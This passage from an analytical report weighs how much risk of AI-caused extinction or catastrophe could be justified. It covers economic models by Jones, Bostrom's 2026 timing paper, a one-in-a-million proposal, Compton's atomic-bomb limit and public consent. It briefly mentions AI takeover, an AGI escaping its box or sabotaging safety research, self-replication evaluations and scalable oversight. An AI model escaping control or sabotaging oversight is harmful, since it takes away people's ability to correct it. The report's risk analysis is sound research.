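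He gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who adds up everybody's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Here L = G, because safe AI doubles the value of the future.

But the example assumes that people would never live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later anyway, AI would only bring that gain forward by a century. This benefit would be small compared with a very long future, so it would justify only a small risk.

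### How much to spend on safety

Even an acceptable risk can be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. He compares the problem with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

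His main case has a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share is 8.3 per cent.

Jones then tried ten million combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent, and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the cases. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it.

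These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. When Jones adds a future population only as large as the present one, the best share in the main case rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis alone justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the welfare of all future people, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

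At γ = 2, which Jones uses in both papers, a 1 per cent extinction risk is well below the 4.9 per cent that growth alone would justify. The same society should therefore build AI and spend heavily on making it safer. A developer whose risk is low enough to justify proceeding hasn't yet shown that it is doing enough to reduce that risk.

### Waiting, and other people's losses

Jones noted that his first paper leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Waiting can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. In his case with γ = 2, 10 per cent growth and half the death rate, a 20 per cent risk of extinction is below the 29 per cent limit. But by his formulas, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered that risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

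*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to Jones's model. Its author later found an error in the code that searched for the best length of pause. In the corrected version, pausing is best under some assumptions.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research directly. In the model, a lab first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows the development path it would have taken anyway. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it to follow that path, instead of half, and can use some of the rest for more safety research.

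In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is again 75 per cent. The delayed path cuts it to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would get from AI over five years. This assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and if it is much less so, the plan fails.

At γ = 2, an 8 per cent risk is still slightly too high for Jones's society to accept in return for infinite wealth, but well below the most it would accept for longer lives. The 75 per cent risk is too high in either case.

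Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that growth justifies less extinction risk than Jones does. They include cases in which AI takes control and humanity dies out only later. With realistic risk aversion, they find that society may prefer not to build transformative AI unless it can eliminate the risk of extinction. This result reverses only if the utility from consumption is unlimited, and even then society would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

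Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each individual faces the same risk. Many people would reject this assumption, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables allow.

All these thresholds are for a society that weighs everyone's gains and losses, which a company might not do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that when private investors decide how much AI capacity to build, they ignore how much their own investment adds to the shared risk.

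Even a company that counts its own losses from a disaster can deploy too soon. In Tan's model of two competing firms, suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and each firm would lose 100 in a disaster. A firm that counts only its own loss will deploy for any prize above about 22. Counting its rival's loss as well would raise that threshold to about 33.

Jones's first paper models a single planner who decides for the whole world, so it leaves out rivals. Including them makes risk aversion much less important. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk in the paper is 4.9 per cent for growth alone and 29 per cent for growth with longer lives. Building AI is therefore justified only if the chance that it is safe is at least about 95 per cent in the first case and 71 per cent in the second. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of building AI, and a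 40 per cent chance of it being safe if they do, those thresholds fall to about 51 and 46 per cent.

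## Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence

In Jones's tables, longer lives justified far more extinction risk than growth did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger of AI seriously, bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on longer lives. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence launched if they care only about how long and how well they live.

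Bostrom starts from the fact that people alive today are going to die anyway. About 170,000 die every day, and without radical medical progress the rest will die within decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Yampolskiy and others have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would soon die without it.

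Philosophers call this standpoint person-affecting. It counts the interests of people who exist and gives no weight to bringing future generations into existence. Bostrom does not claim it is the right standpoint overall.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

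(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. In the general formula, L is the 40 years people would lose and G is the 1,360 years they would gain. Without rivals, the threshold for proceeding is therefore 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent.

The argument for accepting poor odds does not depend on such long lives. A life expectancy of 200 years would justify a risk of up to 80 per cent, and even odds would be enough if safe AI doubled the 40 years to 80. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

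The risk of death from AI that a person could accept depends on how many years they have left. If AI added 20 years to everybody's life, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, but someone with 60 years left could accept only 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would probably mean launching sooner.

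These calculations cover only the risk that everyone dies, which is narrower than this report's definition of catastrophe. Bostrom thinks people might tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, because it might not kill everybody. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one reader replied that AI might instead leave people in inescapable servitude. If that is worse than death, people stand to lose more than 40 years each, and the acceptable risk is lower.

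Rivals can raise a threshold as low as 3 per cent, although similar rivals lowered the threshold in the earlier examples. If they have an 80 per cent chance of building AI, and a 40 per cent chance that the AI they build is safe, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. Someone who values safe AI enough to accept a 3 per cent chance of it loses a great deal by displacing a competitor who is more likely to build it safely.

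### The value of waiting

Launching now may be better than never launching and still be worse than launching later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies each year. Let P be the current risk and r the rate at which it falls. For each person alive, waiting another year costs about

0.025 × (1 − P) × 1,400

expected life-years, which is the chance of dying during the wait multiplied by the life expectancy that a launch would have offered. It gains about

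r × P × 1,400 + 1

where the first part comes from the lower risk and the extra 1 is the year lived in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent. Waiting a year loses 17.5 life-years. If the risk is falling by 10 per cent a year (r = 0.105), waiting gains about 75 life-years, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is falling by only 1 per cent a year, waiting gains about 8, so it is better to launch at once.

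The cost equals the gain when

P = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + r)

which is the risk at which to launch. It depends on how fast safety research is working, and not on how dangerous AI was at the start. The starting risk only affects how long it takes to get there.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% | Risk at launch after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
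| None | None | None | None | None | None | – |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

(This table corrects an error in Bostrom's, which gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A reader found the error by running the formula.) Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

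In this model, launching at exactly even odds is best only if safety research removes about 2.3 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 10 per cent a year, the developer should wait until the chance of safety reaches 81 per cent. If it removes half, the developer should wait for 97 per cent. But the model also implies that launching with a 3 per cent chance of safety is about as good as never having superintelligence.

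Even if superintelligence is worth building at high risk, it may be better to wait than to build it now. If the risk is 50 per cent and falling by 10 per cent a year, people can expect 40 more years of life if superintelligence is never launched and 700 if it is launched today. Launching it after 9.4 years raises that to about 910, even though a fifth of people would die during the wait.

Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes for simplicity that people die at a constant rate, so an average of 40 years left means that 2.5 per cent die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. At that rate, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 6 per cent instead of 19.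 The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still far longer than eight months.

### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. He first discounts later years of life by 3 per cent a year, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Next he assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. Finally he adds mild risk aversion, with γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. (This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's figures for consumption.)

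| Starting risk and yearly fall | Basic model | With discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50%, not falling | No wait | Never launch | No wait | No wait |
| 50%, falling 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
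| 80%, falling 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting affects the choice between launching now and never launching much more than it affects most of the waiting times. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the 40 years of life expected without superintelligence have a present value of about 18 years, and the 1,400 years expected with it have a present value of about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, so the developer needs a 56 per cent chance of safety, slightly better than even odds. If the quality of life after superintelligence is also doubled, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72 per cent.

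The figure of 97 per cent therefore depends on giving full weight to years of life many centuries away. Some people will think that is fair, since those years would be as real to the person living them as this year is to us. A company that used the figure would have to defend that view as well as its estimate of the risk.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates reaching AGI from deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, then to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, and 5 per cent or less after that.

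In this scenario, the best pause between reaching AGI and deploying it is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent. All three pauses are much longer than the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model for research.

If people could also choose when to reach AGI, and today's risk were 50 per cent, the best course would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of about 26 per cent, instead of about 20 per cent five years later.

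This advice assumes that AGI does no harm while researchers study it. Damon Sasi, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the plan amounts to putting AGI in a box. If a system could escape or sabotage the research before its official launch, building it quickly would bring the danger sooner, and the pause would come too late to help.

Bostrom also considers testing the first AGI when nobody knows how dangerous it is. He assumes that it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a system that keeps passing can launch sooner. Tests help only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

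Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to pause, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, which is too short for most of the optimal pauses in his models. A longer pause would require rivals to agree or governments to intervene.

Bostrom worries that government moratoriums could drive work underground or into the military, or become permanent. Progress in chips and algorithms might also continue during a pause and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. An international ban that covered everyone would avoid some of these problems, but if it lasted too long, no country would be left to develop AI. He thinks a short, verified suspension of large training runs by the United States and China might be possible.

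One reader objected that many of the dangers Bostrom lists come from pauses that fail. That is true, but people deciding whether to campaign for a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Future people

The person-affecting standpoint surprised many readers because Bostrom had done much to popularise the opposite one. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he argued that humanity's potential future is so large that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If future people count equally, a few years' delay hardly matters, and nearly all the value depends on whether humanity survives.

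Bostrom recognised long before 2026 that the two standpoints lead to different conclusions about speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, includes the point that a person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people alive now. The 2026 paper develops that view in detail.

The effect of including future people depends on how many are counted. If they would live the same lives with or without AI, and humanity would otherwise survive, counting about 1,300 years of a future population the size of today's raises the threshold from 3 to 50 per cent. Counting about 12,000 years raises it to 90 per cent, and about 135,000 years to 99 per cent. The thresholds would be lower if AI also improved those later lives or protected humanity from other dangers.

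In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

A small sacrifice for future people can also delay the launch considerably. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about their own life but isn't completely selfish could therefore reject most of the recommendations to launch immediately.

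### What living people want

Living people may want their children to have descendants, or simply want humanity to continue, so its survival can matter even without counting the welfare of people who may never exist. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out such preferences, as though a surgeon could choose an operation without asking what the patient wanted.

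Oliver Habryka asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. He thought almost any politician would call that a terrible catastrophe, although nothing in Bostrom's calculation counts against it. Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #156 Part 2*, saying that on this view it would be worth making everyone infertile to give each living person one more second of life. That is a fair criticism of a view that counts only years of life, but the trade could be wrong under a person-affecting view that also counted what living people want.

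Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said that how much they care about the world not ending belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked the question in its simplest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that people may care less about humanity's survival than Habryka thinks, but the 10 per cent example shows that even modest concern can make a large difference.

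Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the fraction of people killed. Under the simplest model, a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years is then as good as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch appalling, but anyone who cares about humanity's survival should think the second is worse, because the first leaves survivors who could rebuild.

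Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is only the highest risk at which launching would still raise life expectancy, and that he did not mean such a risk was acceptable. He also saw other reasons to object to deliberately killing part of the population. His reply answers the accusation that he endorses the killing, but it also means a developer can't use his figure to justify taking a 97 per cent risk.

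### Very long lives and other cures

In the simplest model, a 1,400-year life is worth exactly 35 times as much as a 40-year one. This makes a coin flip between doubling one's remaining years and dying immediately a fair bet, though Bostrom concedes that few people would accept it. With his γ of 0.26, a person would still accept up to a 40 per cent chance of death to double their remaining life, which is probably far more than most people would accept.

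Suppose somebody would accept at most a 13 per cent risk of death to double their remaining life expectancy. If each life lasted exactly its expected length, a person with the same kind of utility function would want at least a 50 per cent chance of safe AI before gambling on 1,400 years of life. Somebody who would accept only a 5 per cent risk for the doubling would want about a 77 per cent chance. Risk aversion can therefore raise the threshold back to 50 per cent or higher without counting any future people.

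Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. Bostrom replies that those years seem less valuable because people now spend them in poor health, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but weak evidence of how much they would risk for another thousand years.

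Mowshowitz calls the 1,400-year estimate a serious error that helped Bostrom reach the answer he wanted. Bostrom said he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The number matters less than Mowshowitz suggests, because even an estimate of 200 years would justify an 80 per cent risk in the simplest model. At a 3 per cent discount rate, endless life would be worth only 2 per cent more than 1,400 years.

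Mowshowitz also points out that almost nobody spends much of their wealth on anti-ageing research. This may be because people don't value long life so highly, or only because one person's money is unlikely to produce a cure in time. He thinks the field should receive far more money and talent.

Better medicine would weaken the case for haste. Yudkowsky recommends cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, to anyone desperate for immortality. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In the scenario with AGI five years away and a risk today of 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine cuts death rates to the post-superintelligence level once AGI arrives. Sasi complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission is serious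 because the case for hurrying depends on people dying before any other cure arrives.

### Is it an argument for going faster?

Much of the anger was about presentation. Mowshowitz thought online readers would predictably reduce the paper to "Bostrom wants to accelerate". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the passage about standpoints "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others may act on. He also objects that the paper does not mention public consent.

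Bostrom refers to "existing people" in the title and states his person-affecting standpoint in the abstract, but he does not repeat that condition when he concludes that surgery is the appropriate comparison. A surgical patient usually risks only their own life, while a failed superintelligence would kill people who wanted to wait and prevent every later generation from existing. The comparison shows that refusing to act can also be fatal, but it makes building superintelligence look more like a private decision than it is.

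In the discussion, Bostrom said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some influence in a "moral parliament", which weights several ethical views by their plausibility. A developer using this approach could give some weight to the people who would die during a delay, but would also have to give weight to the survival of humanity.

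## The one-in-a-million standard and the question of consent

In August 2025 a self-described layperson drafted a proposal that nobody should build an AI system unless it is at least 99.9999 per cent likely not to cause an existential catastrophe. The proposal was posted on LessWrong in June 2026. Its term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and other extremely bad outcomes, such as an AI takeover, which is close to the sense of "catastrophe" used in this report. The limit allows a risk of one in a million, whereas Bostrom's simplest calculation would allow about 970,000 in a million.

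### Adding a probability to Anthropic's scenarios

The proposal starts from the intermediate of Anthropic's three scenarios, in which enough focused work can prevent catastrophe. It adds the word "probably", which raises the question of how probable success has to be. Under the proposal, the company should halt if too much risk remains after all the safety work, as Anthropic had suggested for a near-pessimistic scenario. This makes nearly every intermediate scenario a reason to halt.

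A 1 per cent chance of extinction would be far too high under this rule. Models like Claude 4, released in 2025, would pass because they were too weak to take over. The rule would start to matter only as systems came close to being able to do so.

Part of the reasoning starts from an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who puts existential risk from AI at 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for other people's opinions. If he is right, somebody builds the fatal system in 10 to 20 per cent of possible futures, and a responsible builder ought to notice the danger beforehand. If developers kept each system's risk to one in a million, the total could not be that high, because even 100,000 such systems would together carry a risk of less than 10 per cent.

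Independent evaluators would check the developer's estimate, and doubts from any one of them would stop the project. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because each extra evaluator makes it more likely that somebody wrongly blocks a safe system. Someone who thinks a mistaken delay is much less serious than a mistaken launch could accept that risk.

The one-in-a-million figure has little justification. The proposal's author admits not knowing exactly where the threshold should be and writes that even a one-in-a-million chance seems too high, but still proposes it as the legal limit. By the formula for a developer without rivals, this limit would be right if catastrophe were 999,999 times as bad as safe AI would be good. Safe AI would then add only about a millionth to the value of the future, and hardly anyone who works on safe AI expects so little.

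The standard is easier to defend if the alternative is to build the same system later. If L = 9G, waiting for the risk to fall from 1 per cent to one in a million is worth about a tenth of G, which could justify a long delay. But waiting for it to fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million is worth only about a thousandth of G, and even a short delay might lose more than that.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

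A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The figure rises to 10 billion if we count the 10¹⁶ people who, by a conservative estimate of Bostrom's, might live on Earth in the future.

Häggström doesn't treat either calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh very small probabilities of enormous losses. He would ignore a risk of 1 in 10³⁰, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

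Engineers would find one in a million lenient for an outcome this bad. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. Under this limit, an AI system that ran for a year would have to be ten times as safe as the proposal requires. If the accident killed exactly 1,000 people, the limit would allow one expected death every 10,000 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people.

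Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to demonstrate safety by showing that a design followed the rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this did not make companies examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative. A safety case for a reactor can draw on well-understood physics. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, thinks a theory that allows precise estimates of risk is possible in nuclear physics but probably impossible for AI (*Principles for the AGI Race*).

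### Arthur Compton's limit

The best-known limit on a risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project, although the story may not be true. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer met his superior, Arthur Compton, to discuss the question. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which dates the meeting to 1943, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Compton also told her that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind.

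If Buck was right, Compton set a limit on absolute risk while he feared that Germany was building the same weapon. That makes sense under the general threshold, because a German bomb would have been just as likely to ignite the air as an American one, so s equaled b. As in Yampolskiy's position, any chance that the rival would fail to build then restores the threshold that applies without rivals.

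There are good reasons to doubt the account. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan 2015) gives the reported odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times stricter. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, told Horgan in 1991 that he had quickly found ignition to be incredibly unlikely, and that Compton never saw the calculations. Bethe also wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that no probability was involved because ignition was impossible. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

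Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin showed through detailed calculations that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, however hot the explosion. This gave them a margin of safety but no frequency of disasters from which to derive a probability, so a figure like three in a million could only describe the chance that they had made a mistake.

That chance is hard to make small enough. Suppose a calculation rules out disaster if it is correct, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The total risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported limit. An AI developer with a weaker theory would have to allow for a much greater chance of error.

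The physicists' report ended by recommending further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström takes this as evidence that those in charge did not know the first test would be safe, though the report he cites dates from 1946, a year after the test. He sees a parallel with OpenAI's report on GPT-4. That report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and it called for more research, but OpenAI still released the model.

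### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies make a calculation like Compton's before releasing a very powerful system. They would calculate what he calls the Compton constant, "the probability that we will lose control over it", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. His own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He thinks that if several companies agreed on a method, it would create political pressure to act on the results.

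Tegmark and three colleagues had worked on one way to estimate such a probability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025). The paper models the chance that a weaker AI system can successfully supervise a stronger one, depending on how capable each is. Applying this to superintelligence means extrapolating to systems that nobody has been able to test.

Compton's reported number was a limit, while Tegmark's is an estimate, so a company could publish its Compton constant and still have no rule for when to stop. An estimate of 90 per cent would fail an even-odds test. An estimate of 5 per cent would pass that test but be 50,000 times the limit in the LessWrong proposal. Publication would still let outsiders compare the companies' assumptions, which they can't do when an executive says only that the risk is acceptable.

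### One release or all of them

A limit also has to specify what it covers. Aaronson was willing to accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI as a whole. Häggström warns that if a company applied that figure to GPT-5, it would presumably apply it again to GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies would do the same for their own models. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

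The table assumes that each release exactly meets the limit and that the risks are independent.

| Highest risk per release | Chance of no catastrophe after 20 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | Practically none |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% | 99.99% |

Twenty releases that each just met an even-odds rule would leave humanity with about a one-in-a-million chance of survival. If each release were 99 per cent safe, the chance of surviving them all would fall below even after 69. The LessWrong proposal applies its limit to each new system, but when the limit is a one-in-a-million risk, it hardly matters whether it covers one release or a hundred.

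Real releases are not independent. If twenty releases with a 1 per cent risk each all rely on the same safety method, and it either works for every model or fails on the first, the total risk is only 1 per cent. The true total could therefore lie anywhere between 1 per cent and the 18 per cent that independent releases would give. If the releases do share a method, surviving the early ones would be some evidence that it works.

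But the risk probably also grows as models become more capable. If the first release had a one-in-a-million risk and the risk doubled with each later release, the fourteenth would have a risk of 0.8 per cent and the twentieth 52 per cent. A long safe record with weak models would give little warning of this.

One solution is to set a limit for the whole programme and divide it among the releases. If the world accepted a total risk of 1 per cent over twenty releases, each could have a risk of about 0.05 per cent. Five companies with four releases each would have to share that total, and a company that applied the 1 per cent limit to its own models alone could use up far more than its share. Someone other than the companies would have to set each company's share.

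### A risk nobody agreed to

Even a developer that met the limit would be risking people's lives without asking them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people OpenAI's models might put at risk.

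The objection applies even if the developer's estimate is accurate. A passenger can refuse the jump even if the driver has calculated the risk correctly and most people would think it worthwhile. Coxon and Carlsmith also object to private companies making this decision for everyone. It remains unclear who could give permission.

In medicine, each patient decides whether to consent. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain the problem with extending this to large engineering projects. If every affected person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. Without a veto, some people would face a risk they had not accepted, and Hansson thinks this should not be called "informed consent". Häggström concludes that AI needs collective, democratic consent instead, through elections in which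 AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in late 2025, similarly calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed it. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complained that companies were proceeding without broad public consent.

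Under the statement, a system could be built only if scientists thought it safe and the public wanted it. Neither condition includes a number. The optimistic majority in the 2023 survey of AI researchers came close to a consensus on better than even odds, but not to a consensus that AI would be safe, because many of those optimists still saw a real chance of extinction.

### Who would decide

*An International Agreement* describes how such a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into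 better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI.

These limits apply to computing power because inspectors can find chips and check how they are being used, but can't measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The limits are a rough substitute for measuring that risk, since better algorithms mean that 10²⁴ calculations can train a more capable model every year.

The agreement would give most of humanity little say. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and the paper favors keeping the number of parties needed to change the terms small. Other countries could join, but their citizens would have no more control over the prohibition than they now have over the companies. The proposal is still arguably more legitimate than a company's decision, because governments answer to more people than a board does, though the Chinese government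 does not answer to voters.

Saunders sets a more flexible standard. He asks people making a dangerous decision to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for it as circumstances allow. He says they should consult legislatures, other countries and the public where possible, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. He also doubts that people who have spent years making a system safe can judge its dangers critically.

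Saunders's experience at OpenAI explains part of this. The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework left open whether OpenAI would release a system at the "Critical" risk level, which could endanger humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy one. Saunders and others argued that the company should commit to not releasing such a system unless it first reduced the risk, and OpenAI did so. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

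Oliver Habryka has argued that a company should be accountable to a few trusted people who examine its decisions closely, in a way that outsiders can see. He thinks a company that tries to answer to "the public" is constantly misunderstood and ends up communicating only through its press office. A small trusted group might well judge a safety argument better than voters would, but it could not consent on the voters' behalf.

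Saunders wants anyone who imposes a serious risk on others to have overwhelming evidence of net benefit, as well as the authority to impose it. He suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the costs. If L = G, that requires a 91 per cent chance of a safe outcome, and if L = 9G, about 99 per cent. After readers questioned the factor of ten, he withdrew it for extinction risk and suggested something like a 95 per cent chance that the decision was beneficial overall, after allowing for one's own bias. He also thought that a one-in-1,000 chance of ending the world would probably have been too high for the first atomic test.

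### What people say they would accept

Most polls ask about AI in general, not about a specific risk. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64 per cent consisted of 30 per cent who said never and 34 per cent who would wait for confirmation of safety.

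The organisation that published the poll also campaigns for a ban, and "proven safe" could mean anything from strong evidence to certainty. The poll still makes it difficult for a company to claim that the American public has agreed to even odds. It covered only Americans, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

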